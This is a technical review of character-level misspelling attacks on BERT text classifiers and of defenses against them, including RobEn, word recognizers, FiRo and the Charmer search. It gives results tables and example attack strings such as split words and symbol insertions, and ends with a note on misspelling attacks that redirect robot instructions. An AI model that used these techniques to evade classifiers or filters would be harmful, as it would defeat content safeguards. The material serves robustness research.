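Even on RTE, most texts had fewer than nine encodings. Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of test texts with more than 10,000 encodings as successful attacks without checking them, so the reported robust accuracy is at most 0.01 percentage points too low.

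The row for connected components is below 100% because the method guarantees a single code only for vocabulary words. A rare surname two edits away from every vocabulary word gets the code for unknown strings, but one well-chosen edit can bring it within one edit of a vocabulary word, and it then gets that word's code.

The check doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it works as easily for BERT as for a small network. Subword tokenization, which was an obstacle to certified training, isn't a problem here because it happens after the encoding. Certified methods such as LipsLev give only a lower bound, but they can cover attackers that RobEn leaves out. For example, *CERT-ED* (2024) is meant to guarantee robustness against any attacker who inserts, deletes or replaces a limited number of tokens, while RobEn assumes that the number of words stays the same.

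This shortcut does not work for a corrector that reads context, because its output for one word can depend on how the attacker spelled the others. The possible outputs for each word therefore cannot be found separately and then combined. Jones and colleagues add that a corrector's wrong guesses vary with the misspelling, so computing its robust accuracy would require trying all the misspelled texts.

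### An edit in every word

The main experiment allowed one edit in every word. Jones and colleagues compared RobEn with undefended BERT, BERT trained on four randomly misspelled copies of each example, and BERT behind the 2019 semi-character recognizer. For each task they trained a new recognizer on misspelled copies of the task's training texts and used neutral backoff, which had worked best for Pruthi and colleagues. The table gives percent accuracy under the beam-search attack, and its last two columns give RobEn's accuracy under every allowed attack.

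| Task | BERT | Data augmentation | Recognizer | RobEn, connected components | RobEn, agglomerative | Connected components, every attack | Agglomerative, every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.7 | 17.1 | 53.2 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 10.0 | 1.0 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 17.4 | 27.6 | 52.0 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 0.7 | 15.4 | 23.0 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
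| QNLI | 0.7 | 10.7 | 32.3 | 71.5 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| RTE | 1.8 | 1.4 | 21.3 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 46.6 | 49.8 |
| Average | 6.6 | 12.2 | 35.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 70.0 | 71.3 |

The agglomerative encoding's worst-case accuracy is 36 points higher than the recognizer's accuracy under a limited beam search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search tried only deletions in longer words, and added letters had hurt BERT more than dropped ones when it was used with the same kind of recognizer.

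The recognizer did much worse than it had in 2019, when BERT's accuracy on film reviews with the recognizer was 68.0% against an attacker who could edit two words. Here it was 53.2% against an attacker who could edit every word. Each extra word gives the attacker another chance to find a misspelling that the recognizer gets wrong, and the errors add up. With an edit allowed in every word, RobEn's robust accuracy on SST-2 was 80.7%, higher than the recognizer's 75.0% against a single edit per review. Undefended BERT had different clean accuracies in the two experiments (93.8% and 90.3%), so a few points of that difference may come from the setup. RobEn also beat the 74.9% that Po-Sen Huang and colleagues certified on SST-2 with interval bounds, which covered at most three replaced characters and no insertions or deletions.

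Data augmentation gave little protection. On MRPC, BERT's accuracy was 1.0% with augmentation and 10.0% without any defense. But the augmentation used four random copies per example, which is a weak form of noise training. Jones and colleagues left out adversarial training because earlier work had found little advantage over augmentation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later obtained much better results by training against Charmer, but nobody has yet tested a model trained that way on text with an edit in every word.

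The average also hides a failure on RTE. The task has two possible answers, so always giving the more common one is right at least half of the time, even under attack. The agglomerative encoding's robust accuracy there is 49.8%, so the defended model is no more useful under attack than that strategy. On the other five tasks, the codes evidently preserve enough information to be useful. They lower clean accuracy by about ten points on average, and attacks lower accuracy by only another five.

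The guarantee holds only against attackers who follow the rules the clusters were built for. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later broke the defense by relaxing just one of those rules.

### Four words are enough

Because the encodings are easy to enumerate, Jones and colleagues could also compute exact robust accuracy against an attacker who may edit at most *b* words of each text. They left out the encodings that need more than *b* edited words. Accuracy fell as *b* rose from zero to 4, and allowing more edits did no further damage on any task.

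This is because all the allowed edits of most words get the same code, so these edits don't change the model's input. A typical text has only a few words whose code an attacker can change. The number of allowed versions of a text, which averages 10⁹⁷ per SST-2 review, is therefore a poor measure of how hard the attack is for RobEn to resist. Against the recognizer, by contrast, an attacker can target almost every word.

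### Codes for shuffled letters

The same method works for other kinds of misspelling if the clusters are rebuilt for them. Jones and colleagues tested an attacker who can reorder the inner letters of every word in any way. A beam search that tried five random orders per word reduced undefended BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%.

For this attack, two words need the same code only if they have the same first, last and inner letters, like "form" and "from". Reordering a string's inner letters never changes its cluster, even if the string is outside the vocabulary. All reordered versions of a text therefore share one encoding, so clean accuracy, attack accuracy and robust accuracy are equal. With connected components, average accuracy was 81.4%, about five points below undefended BERT on clean text. The loss was 0.6 points on SST-2 (93.2% against 93.8%) but almost ten on RTE (61.4%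 against 71.1%).

The result is ten points better than the 71.3% for single edits because few English words are rearrangements of each other, so this clustering discards much less information. Like Sakaguchi and colleagues' semi-character code, it ignores the order of inner letters, but it outputs a word that BERT can take as input instead of a list of counts. These clusters do not protect against added or missing letters.

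*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes a still simpler code that needs no vocabulary. It sorts the inner letters of each word alphabetically, so "embedding" and all its jumbled forms become "ebddeimng". According to Sperduti and Moreo, a 2021 experiment trained word vectors on the British National Corpus with every word sorted this way. On 17 standard tests, these vectors were almost as good as those learned from the original text and much better than those learned from jumbled text. This fits the small loss on SST-2. But a pretrained BERT would not recognize a sorted string like "ebddeimng", so RobEn uses real words as codes.

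### Synonyms and hashes

Merging similar strings is one case of a more general method, in which the defender lists the substitutions an attacker may make and gives interchangeable items the same code. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) applies this method to attacks that replace words with synonyms. The algorithm goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest. Each word takes the code of its closest synonym that already has one, or becomes its own code if no synonym has one, and then gives its code to any synonyms still without one. Two settings limit how far apart the vectors of two synonyms may be and how many synonyms each word may have. If these limits are too loose, words with different meanings get the same code.

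This method's task is easier than RobEn's because it merges words that mean nearly the same thing. RobEn clusters words by spelling, which has little to do with meaning, so its clusters contain unrelated words like "at" and "abet", and every merger can lose information that matters to the classifier.

Other designs give similar spellings similar, but not necessarily identical, codes. In *On-Device Text Representations Robust To Misspellings via Projections*, Sankar, Ravi and Kozareva (2019) computed each word's representation from its spelling with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar inputs similar outputs. They wanted to save memory on phones, since the model needs no table of word vectors. Misspelling attacks lowered the accuracy of their classifiers by an average of 2.94%, compared with 11.44% for BERT. Learned or structured word vectors can have a similar effect. In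 *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a typo changed a language model's predictions 7.6% less than it did with ordinary subword vectors. However, a misspelling can still change the classifier's input slightly, so an attacker can try many misspellings to find the most damaging one, and the defender can no longer check every case by trying a few codes.

### What the codes lose without context

RobEn gives a string the same code wherever it occurs, so, like a dictionary-based corrector, it can't use context to resolve ambiguous misspellings like "thaught". RobEn also merges words that were spelled correctly. Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, give the example of an ordinary news sentence about the television host Alex Trebek, who was recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. RobEn turns "host" into "heart", "Trebek" into "think", and "minor heart attack in Los Angeles" into "mother heart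 attack in less angeles".

A classifier trained on such text can cope better than expected, since it learns that "mother" sometimes stands for "minor". But if both words could fit a sentence, it can't tell which was meant. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect corrector, one that always restored the original word, would have higher fidelity than their codes and be just as stable. They leave open how to use context in stable encodings. This is difficult because context has to come from the other words in the text, which the attacker also controls.

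FiRo, which Nguyen and Chen present as a preprocessor for any classifier, uses a little context and limits the damage it can do. It handles each word in two steps:

1. **Look at the neighbors.** It turns each word into a vector much as the semi-character network does, with an average of the inner letters in place of their counts. It then mixes this vector *h<sub>i</sub>* with those of the two adjacent words, *αh<sub>i</sub>* + ½(1 − *α*)(*h<sub>i−1</sub>* + *h<sub>i+1</sub>*), where *α* is a weight learned in training.
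2. **Choose from a short list.** It collects all words in a vocabulary of 100,000 that are within one edit of the input string, which are always fewer than 100, and uses the mixed vector to choose the most probable one.

The list limits what an attacker can achieve with any one word, and because the window is small, an edit can affect the output for at most three words. Nguyen and Chen also tried self-attention, in which the output for a word depends on other words, weighted according to their content. These versions were less robust than FiRo, even when attention reached only the adjacent words. A version without any context was also worse than FiRo.

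To compare the front ends, Nguyen and Chen made ten increasingly misspelled copies of each text and measured the share of output words that matched the clean original. They call this share fidelity, but it differs from Fid in RobEn's formula. Their robustness score is 1 when all copies of a text give the same output and falls as the number of different outputs grows.

| Front end | Fidelity | Robustness |
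|---|---|---|
| RobEn, agglomerative | 0.678 | 0.931 |
| Recognizer, unknown words become UNK | 0.863 | 0.811 |
| FiRo | 0.910 | 0.962 |

RobEn's fidelity score of 0.678 overstates how much information its codes lose. An encoding that swapped every word for a different one, without ever merging two, would score zero even though a classifier trained on it would lose no information. The robustness score comes from random misspellings, so it is weak evidence of how well RobEn resists an attacker who looks for the most damaging misspelling.

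Nguyen and Chen ran such attacks on the same six GLUE tasks, using a beam search that could edit up to seven words per text. When the search targeted plain BERT and the front end then processed the resulting texts, FiRo had higher accuracy than RobEn. When the search targeted the front end and BERT together, which is the adaptive attack that matters here, FiRo was more accurate only with a limit of up to three edited words if BERT had trained on FiRo's output, or up to five if BERT had trained on the original text. At higher limits, RobEn was more accurate.

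This fits the finding that an attacker gains nothing against RobEn after the fourth word. But more edits keep lowering FiRo's accuracy. The comparison may even favor FiRo at higher numbers of edits, because its figures come from a search that can miss successful attacks. Both systems lost accuracy more slowly than adversarially trained BERT, which Nguyen and Chen trained further on equal parts clean and adversarial text until it stopped improving on held-out attacks.

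FiRo's output is close enough to normal text that an existing classifier can use it without retraining, and retraining barely changed accuracy, but RobEn needs a classifier trained on its codes for every task. FiRo also preserves names better. On CoNLL-2003, which tests whether a model can find the names of people, places and organizations in news text, FiRo did better than RobEn at every noise level, including none. The attacks in that test targeted plain BERT, so the results don't show whether FiRo can protect names from an attacker who knows about it.

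## What attackers do once they know the front end

An attacker who knows about a front end can search for misspellings that get past it and try kinds of edits its designers didn't plan for. Pruthi et al. and Jones et al. tested their front ends against searches of the whole system, but allowed only the edits the front ends were built to handle. When Abad Rocamora et al. lifted those limits in the paper that introduced Charmer, each front end failed on every SST-2 review that BERT had classified correctly with it.

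### Testing the whole system

Research on image classification had already shown why a defense should be tested with an attack designed for it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in 2018 that several published defenses looked strong mainly because they hid the gradient that standard attacks follow. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once the attackers worked around that obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that evaluators should design an attack for each defense instead of running a standard one.

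Front ends for text also block gradients. A word recognizer outputs its most probable word, so a tiny change in its input usually leaves the output the same and occasionally swaps one whole word for another. RobEn looks up its codes in a table, and an attacker can't follow a gradient through that step either.

But a query attack needs no gradient, because it uses only the score that the whole system returns for each text. If the defended system is *C*(*W*(*x*)), the attacker tries to raise

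$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x})=\max_{\hat{y}\neq y}C_{\hat{y}}\big(W(\tilde{x})\big)-C_y\big(W(\tilde{x})\big)$$

which is the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The attack succeeds when this reaches zero. The attacker never has to see what *W* wrote, since a misspelling that *W* repairs leaves the score where it was, and one that *W* mishandles may raise it. The same program can attack BERT alone, BERT behind a recognizer and BERT behind RobEn.

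Early tests of spell checkers corrected texts that an attacker had already finished, so the attacker could not adapt to the checker. Testing on the same misspelled texts each time is still useful for comparing models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares two algorithms for training neural networks on text that contains the four kinds of edit from Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. Every model reads the same corrupted files, which makes the comparison fair, and the paper describes them as a benchmark rather than an adaptive attack. A model could do well on these files and still fail against someone who searches for its weak points.

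### How Charmer searches

Charmer searches a defended system the same way it searches an undefended one. It tests every position with a space, then tries every character at the 20 most damaging positions. On "the movie was miserable", the first step produces texts such as "the movie was mis rable", "the mov ie was miserable" and "themovie was miserable". If the most damaging edit doesn't fool the system, the search starts again from the edited text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow up to ten rounds by default. Each round takes more than a thousand queries, too many for an attacker with limited access, but most attacks end well before the tenth round. A faster version tries characters at only one position per round. Against undefended BERT on SST-2, it still succeeded on every review, with an average of 1.74 edits instead of 1.47.

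Charmer ranks all the places again after every edit. The older attacks DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words once and then work down the list, although the first misspelling can change which of the remaining words matters most. On the same reviews, DeepWordBug fooled undefended BERT 81.39% of the time and TextBugger 68.49%.

### The five constraints

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that front ends had looked effective because of the rules that earlier tests imposed on the attacker. They list five:

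- No word may have more than one edit.
- The first letter of a word must stay the same.
- The last letter of a word must stay the same.
- Words of fewer than four letters are off limits.
- The attacker may use only lowercase English letters.

The list merges the rules of two papers. Jones and colleagues did allow edits in three-letter words, as in "thae" and "wis". Pruthi and colleagues had two further rules: attackers could not edit very common words, and they could replace a letter only with its neighbor on the keyboard. So an attack that obeys all five constraints already has more freedom than Pruthi and colleagues' 2019 attack.

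The constraints are meant to keep each word recognizable, but the people who first disguised words to get past filters did not follow them. Lee and Ng took the spellings "v1@gra" and "mort gage" from the spam of the early 2000s. Both break the constraint on characters, and "v1@gra" also has two edits in one word.

Lifting the constraints on first and last letters adds relatively few spellings. If an attacker may make one lowercase edit anywhere in a word of *L* letters, with no two neighbors alike, the word has 26(2*L* + 1) spellings, including the original. "Miserable" goes from 390 to 494. The four words together go from about 432 million versions to about 4.7 billion, roughly eleven times as many. However, neither front end is designed to handle the new spellings. RobEn assigns a misspelling to a word only if their outer letters match, and the semi-character recognizer encodes the first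 and last letters separately on the assumption that they are correct.

### Results with and without the constraints

On SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a recognizer of the 2019 design and put it in front of a ready-made BERT classifier. They also trained a BERT classifier on RobEn's agglomerative codes. Clean accuracy was 92.43% for BERT alone, 88.53% with the recognizer and 83.94% with RobEn. They then ran Charmer with all five constraints, with none, and with each one removed in turn. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only reviews that the system classified correctly before the attack, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

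| Constraints on the attacker | ASR, recognizer | ASR, RobEn | Accuracy left, recognizer | Accuracy left, RobEn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 | 26.3 | 83.1 |
| Short words allowed | 74.61 | 0.96 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Several edits per word allowed | 74.09 | 5.46 | 22.9 | 79.4 |
| Last letter may change | 93.91 | 71.72 | 5.4 | 23.7 |
| First letter may change | 98.58 | 88.93 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
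| Other characters allowed | 99.22 | 98.09 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| None | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With all five constraints in place, the attack succeeded on only 7 of the 732 reviews that RobEn's classifier got right. When the attack could use other characters, with nothing else changed, it succeeded on 718. RobEn's guarantee still holds because it never covered such characters.

The recognizer, by contrast, often failed even under the constraints. Charmer obeyed all of them and still fooled it on seven reviews in ten, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues overstate its success when they write that front ends of this kind work only under the constraints. In the 2019 experiment, two edits per review had lowered accuracy with neutral backoff from 88.3% to 68.0%, an ASR of 23%. Charmer could make more edits and replace a letter with any other. The recognizer still helped under these conditions, because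 BERT alone had an ASR of 96.65%.

Without constraints on the attack, the recognizer made BERT easier to fool. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool BERT behind the recognizer, compared with 1.47 for BERT alone.

Some of the low numbers in the table may be partly due to how Charmer searches. Two lowercase insertions in the middle of "miserable" usually produce a string more than one edit away from every vocabulary word, and RobEn then gives it the code for unknown strings. An attacker who may edit a word twice should therefore be able to erase most words from the classifier's input, yet the ASR was only 5.46%. Charmer adds one edit at a time, and the first insertion leaves RobEn's code unchanged, so the score doesn't indicate that a second insertion in the same word would help. A search that tried both together would probably succeed far more often, though the paper does not test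 this.

Results on other tasks confirm that the search misses some attacks. On QNLI, lifting the ban on changing short words lowered the attack success rate against RobEn from 1.05% to 0.79%. A perfect search would have succeeded at least as often, because every attack allowed under the ban was still allowed without it.

On the three tasks with pairs of sentences, the attacker edited only the second sentence. The table shows ASR in percent.

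| Task | BERT alone, no constraints | Recognizer, all five | Recognizer, none | RobEn, all five | RobEn, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100.00 | 87.39 | 100.00 | 2.93 | 100.00 |
| QNLI | 97.68 | 43.05 | 86.38 | 1.05 | 98.56 |
| RTE | 97.01 | 42.17 | 92.17 | 2.96 | 65.93 |

The pattern is the same as on SST-2, but less extreme. On QNLI the recognizer still helped somewhat against an unconstrained attacker, leaving about 10% accuracy. RobEn's 65.93% on RTE looks better than it is, because its clean accuracy was 48.74%, slightly worse than always predicting the same label.

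### Openings that a front end creates

BERT alone is vulnerable to nearly any misspelling, and a front end that merely failed to help would leave it equally vulnerable. Attacks on the recognizer need fewer edits, which suggests that it also creates new weaknesses. Abad Rocamora and colleagues print a few attacked reviews alongside the front ends' output, which give direct evidence of some of the weaknesses. Others follow from how the front ends work, but the paper doesn't test them separately.

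The simplest attack is to make the front end remove a word of the attacker's choice. When a string can't be identified, the recognizer with neutral backoff outputs "a", and RobEn outputs BERT's mask symbol. In one printed example, the attacker changed "charming" to "æharming", and RobEn replaced the word with the mask. Under RobEn's rules, "the film is ne%ver dull" should reach the classifier as "the film is", then a mask, then "dull", though a person would still read "never". This attack can only remove words, so it is most useful on sentences whose meaning depends on one or two words.

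A wrong correction does more harm because it adds a meaning that was not there. The recognizer turned "antounding", a misspelling of "astounding", into "annoying", which made a favorable review of a film's acting and music read as a complaint. This single edit obeys all five constraints. Only the 2019 rule about neighboring keys would have excluded it, because *n* is not next to *s*. In another favorable review, the attacker changed "to embark" to "td embark", and the recognizer wrote "bad embraces". Without the recognizer, BERT would have received "td" as a meaningless fragment instead of "bad", a strongly negative word in a film review.

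An attacker who can see only the final score needs luck or many queries to find such strings, but one with a copy of the front end could do much of the work in advance. RobEn's codes are a fixed table, so an attacker could list every edit that moves a word into another cluster without querying the classifier, and the list would work against every system that uses the same codes. Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both present reuse across tasks as an advantage of their designs, but it may also help attackers. Character attacks transfer poorly between models that don't share a front end. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that at most 55.48% of the texts that fooled one model also fooled a different one, and on AG News at most 9.77% did. They did not test transfer between systems that share a front end.

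Spaces are a particular problem because both front ends take the boundaries between words as given. Splitting a word therefore gives the front end two chances to be wrong. The printed examples include:

| Original word | What the attacker wrote | What the front end passed on |
|---|---|---|
| charming | ch rming | cold running (recognizer) |
| desperate | des perate | does pleasure (recognizer) |
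| astounding | asto nding | also nothing (RobEn) |
| affecting | aff ecting | adolf eating (RobEn) |

The attacker needed one edit for each. "Des perate" keeps all its letters in order, and a reader would hardly pause at it, but the recognizer made a bleak review sound pleasant. Of the six edits in the printed attacks on RobEn, five put a space into a word. Charmer is well suited to finding this weakness because it tests each position by inserting a space there.

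Removing a space should also work. "Themovie" is one string, so the front ends can return at most one word for it, and if they don't recognize it, a single edit erases two words. None of the printed examples show this. Keller and colleagues found that the 2019 recognizer restored text badly when spaces were missing, although their attack did not search for the most harmful places to remove them.

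The last opening is that the front end and the classifier read characters differently, so an attacker can use a character that only one of them can read. The version of BERT that Jones and colleagues used converts text to lowercase and drops accents, so it reads "misérable" as "miserable". RobEn's table contains only spellings that use the letters a to z. Unless something removes the accent first, RobEn will treat "misérable" as unknown and mask it, and the classifier will lose a word that it could have read without the defense. This is an inference from how the two components work. The experiment that allowed other characters also allowed spaces and symbols, so its 98.09% does not show how much each contributed.

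A defender could fix the accent problem by normalizing characters before the front end reads them, and could also remove symbols from inside words, turning "ne%ver" back into "never". Both systems would still be vulnerable. When Charmer could change first letters but had to use only lowercase English letters, it fooled the recognizer on 98.58% of reviews and RobEn on 88.93%. Jones and colleagues' method lets a defender rebuild the clusters for a wider set of edits, but then many more words would share a misspelling. "Was" and "has" share none while the outer letters are fixed, but they would share dozens if first letters could change. Since short, common words have many such neighbors, the defender would have to either merge words that the classifier needs to tell apart or let attackers switch between them.

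### Is adversarial training the better route?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that front ends give a false sense of robustness and that adversarial training is the more promising defense. BERT trained against Charmer kept 69.5% accuracy, with an attack success rate of 20.34%, but it faced only one edit per review. The attacks on the front ends succeeded 100% of the time using Charmer's ordinary settings, which allow up to ten edits by default, and the paper gives no separate limit for that experiment. The two success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

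The published averages do allow a fairer comparison for the recognizer. Charmer stops as soon as it succeeds, and it succeeded on every review that the recognizer and BERT had classified correctly, after an average of 1.28 edits. Every success took at least one edit, and those that took more took at least two. If *s* is the share that took exactly one, then

$$1.28\ \ge\ s+2(1-s)\quad\Rightarrow\quad s\ \ge\ 0.72$$

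The attack succeeded with a single unconstrained edit on at least 72% of these reviews, and accuracy after one edit was at most about 25%. Charmer's first round runs the same search regardless of the limit on later rounds, so these one-edit results are comparable with those from the training experiment.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after one unconstrained edit |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 92.4 | 33.3 |
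| BERT behind the recognizer | 88.5 | at most 25 |
| BERT trained against Charmer | 87.2 | 69.5 |

The trained model beat the recognizer by more than 40 points, although their clean accuracy was almost equal. This strongly supports the paper's conclusion for the recognizer and single edits. The recognizer also did at least eight points worse than no defense.

The evidence against RobEn is weaker when attackers can make only one edit. A single edit was enough in three of the four printed attacks on it, but four examples are too few to establish a success rate.

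It is also unclear how well the trained model would survive the larger attack. Suppose every further edit fooled the same share of the remaining reviews as the first one did, 20.34%. After ten edits, about 10% of the reviews would be left, and accuracy would be around 9%. Against BERT alone, the first edit succeeded 64.02% of the time. A constant success rate would mean an average of 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56 edits per success, but the actual average was 1.47, so later edits were somewhat more effective than the first. If that is also true of the trained model, its accuracy would be lower than 9%. But training may have changed how damage accumulates, and only an experiment could show whether it did.

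The trained model was also better prepared for the test. It had learned from the same attack, including its symbols, spaces and changes to outer letters, while the recognizer was designed around experiments with inner-letter edits. One could also train a recognizer on Charmer's misspellings and change its encoding so that it does not rely on the outer letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not do this, so their results are evidence against two particular front ends more than against repairing text before classifying it.

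Front ends did better under some conditions. Pruthi and colleagues tested both defenses against the same one-edit attack on inner letters. BERT kept 75.0% accuracy with their recognizer and 47.0% with adversarial training, though that training was much weaker than the later version. RobEn kept 83.1% accuracy against an attacker who makes up to ten edits and obeys all five constraints, but the paper has no result for the trained model under the same attack.

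### Can people still read the text?

Without the constraints, the attacker might change what a reader understands. Jones and colleagues chose their rules with this risk in mind. Rayner and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment gives the rules some support, since wrong letters at the beginning of words slowed readers more than wrong letters in the middle.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that the rules protect the meaning of every word, which is more than a classification task requires, since a reviewer's opinion can still be clear after a word is lost. They also compared the attacked sentences with the originals, using the cosine similarity between vectors from a neural sentence encoder. Against the recognizer, similarity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.85 with them, evidently because an unconstrained attacker needs fewer edits (1.28 on average instead of 2.08), which outweighs any extra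 damage from each edit. An average SST-2 review has about 106 characters, so the unconstrained attacker typically changed around one in a hundred.

This is reasonable evidence that the texts stayed close to the originals, but the encoder is itself a language model and does not process misspelled text as a person would. The paper also warns about another automatic measure, naturalness. GPT-2, an early language model, rates "This film is bad" as far more natural than "This film is goodd", so a naturalness test would give the better score to the sentence with the opposite meaning.

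Edit distance has a similar weakness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note in their work on certified robustness that well-known attacks limit the distance to keep their changes imperceptible. But "misreable" is two edits from "miserable" and easy to read, while "harming" is one edit from "charming" and means something else. Some of Charmer's attacks on undefended BERT also change the meaning. In one MNLI example, the statement that certain articles "are not able to be searched" became "are Got able to be searched". A reader who took "Got" for a typo might well conclude that the articles can be searched, in which case the correct label has changed too and BERT made no mistake.

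Other attacks, including "p4art", "for$ce" and most of the words that Charmer split with a space, don't hinder a human reader. They are easier to read than "thae mvie wis misreable", which Jones and colleagues' rules allow. An edit in every word probably makes a review harder to read than one odd character anywhere in it.

Human readers would have to judge how many of the successful attacks are fair. Pruthi and colleagues ran such a check, but only on attacks that changed inner letters. The same check on Charmer's unconstrained attacks would show how far to discount their 100% success rate. Readers would have to reject a very large share of these attacks for the front ends to count as effective defenses. If they rejected half of the successful texts against RobEn, and Charmer could find no acceptable substitute for any of them, accuracy would still be only about 42%, half of what it was before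 the attack.

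## What each defense costs on clean text

In the three main studies of front ends, the loss of accuracy on clean text ranged from 0.1 to more than 13 percentage points. The studies used different data and training, so the losses are comparable only within a study. All figures are for BERT, in percent.

| Study and test data | Defense | Clean accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | None | 90.3 | – |
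| | Data augmentation | 90.2 | 0.1 |
| | Recognizer, pass-through | 89.8 | 0.5 |
| | Adversarial training | 89.6 | 0.7 |
| | Recognizer, background | 89.3 | 1.0 |
| | After the Deadline | 89.0 | 1.3 |
| | Recognizer, neutral word | 88.3 | 2.0 |
| Jones and colleagues, average of six tasks | None | 86.2 | – |
| | Data augmentation | 83.1 | 3.1 |
| | Recognizer, neutral word | 78.2 | 8.0 |
| | RobEn, agglomerative | 76.1 | 10.1 |
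| | RobEn, connected components | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, SST-2 | None | 92.4 | – |
| | Recognizer, neutral word | 88.5 | 3.9 |
| | RobEn, agglomerative | 83.9 | 8.5 |

The versions of noise training in the first two studies lowered clean accuracy only a little, but they also gave little protection. Training against Charmer protected BERT much better but lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by about five points, more than the recognizer did in the same study.

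The loss on clean text from the recognizer itself ranges from 2 to 8 points, mostly because the tasks differ. On SST-2, Jones and colleagues measured a loss of 4.2 points, close to the 3.9 in the third study.

The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues put the same front ends before three recurrent classifiers that read words, characters or both. No front end lowered these classifiers' clean accuracy by more than one point, and several raised it slightly. A word-level classifier already treats rare words as UNK, so it loses little when a recognizer discards them. BERT can often use those words, so it can lose more accuracy without them.

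### How correct words get lost

Much of the damage comes from words that the front end doesn't know. In Pruthi and colleagues' paraphrase test, replacing these words with a neutral word lowered BERT's score by five points because it erased names. Passing them through unchanged didn't lower the score, so the choice of backoff accounts for the whole loss. Jones and colleagues capped each recognizer's vocabulary at 10,000 words and didn't try pass-through, so part of their eight-point loss may also come from the backoff.

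Spell checkers can also damage correctly spelled names. *Learning Robust Named Entity Recognizers From Noisy Data With Retrieval Augmentation* (Ai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports how many of the 3,890 names in WNUT-17, a collection of social media text, were correct after noise was added and again after correction. At the lightest noise level, 1,743 names were still correct. Hunspell, a dictionary-based checker, reduced that to 1,695, although it raised the share of all words that were correct from 68.9% to 72.8%. Natas, a neural corrector, left 878 names correct, so it must have damaged at least 865, about half of those the noise had spared. Adding a checking step to Natas avoided this net loss. At the heaviest noise level, Hunspell raised the number of correct names from 510 to 854. A corrector is therefore most likely to harm names when the text needs little correction.

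Giving the corrector a better dictionary helps but may not be enough. *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021) compared the correctors Hunspell and Natas with noise-aware training on tasks that label each word of a text. The correctors changed so many correct words that the researchers added every word of the test texts to their dictionaries, which a real system could rarely do. The correctors still did worse than noise-aware training. The paper attributes Natas's trouble with names to their rarity in written text.

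Over-correction gets worse when the subject matter changes. The context-based corrector in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) did worse on Wikipedia articles than earlier results had suggested. Articles on obscure topics repeat rare terms, and the corrector tended to wrongly change the same name each time it appeared. It also changed "billion" to "million", a mistake that is hard to avoid without knowing the facts.

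A more cautious corrector damages fewer words but misses more mistakes. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 17th Dutch-Belgian Information Retrieval Workshop* (2018) tested ways to find misspellings in online forum posts that mention drugs such as Gleevec. Flagging every word missing from the CELEX dictionary found 94% of the mistakes, but about half of the flagged words were correct. A stricter rule that used a word's rarity and its similarity to other words flagged no correct words in the test but found only 38% of the mistakes.

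RobEn's losses on clean text come from its shared codes, and they grow as the codes cover more kinds of edits. In Jones and colleagues' tests of connected components, scores fell by 13.5 points with the codes for single edits and by only 4.8 with those for shuffled inner letters, with no loss on MRPC.

### Which tasks lose most

Jones and colleagues tested six widely differing tasks. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy on each task without a defense and by how many points each defense lowered it.

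| Task | BERT alone | Data augmentation | Recognizer | RobEn, agglomerative | RobEn, connected components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 10.7 | 13.2 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 15.5 | 18.9 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 7.6 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 18.4 |

The recognizer's second-smallest drop is on SST-2, a sentiment task, where a review's opinion often survives the loss of a name or a rare word. RobEn's agglomerative codes, however, lower the SST-2 score by 10.7 points, much more than they lower scores on the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP.

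A likely reason is that the paraphrase tasks compare two texts. RobEn encodes both the same way, so words that the texts share still match, even if the code is the wrong word for them. A short review has no second text, and a code shared by several words can obscure the one word that expresses the opinion.

MNLI and RTE also use pairs of texts, but the classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Matching words are not enough for this, because the answer can depend on a single name or quantity. If two words with different meanings share a code, a sentence with one of them can appear to support a sentence with the other. With agglomerative codes, accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 69.1%.

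The losses on RTE are large relative to BERT's margin over guessing, which would score about 50%. BERT alone scores 21.1 points above guessing, compared with 9.2 points with agglomerative codes and only 4.9 with the recognizer. On SST-2, BERT with agglomerative codes keeps about three quarters of its margin over guessing.

### Correcting instructions to a robot

Over-correction can also change what a machine does. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Misspelling "stove" as "staove" in "put the bowl on the stove", for example, could make the robot put the bowl on a plate instead.

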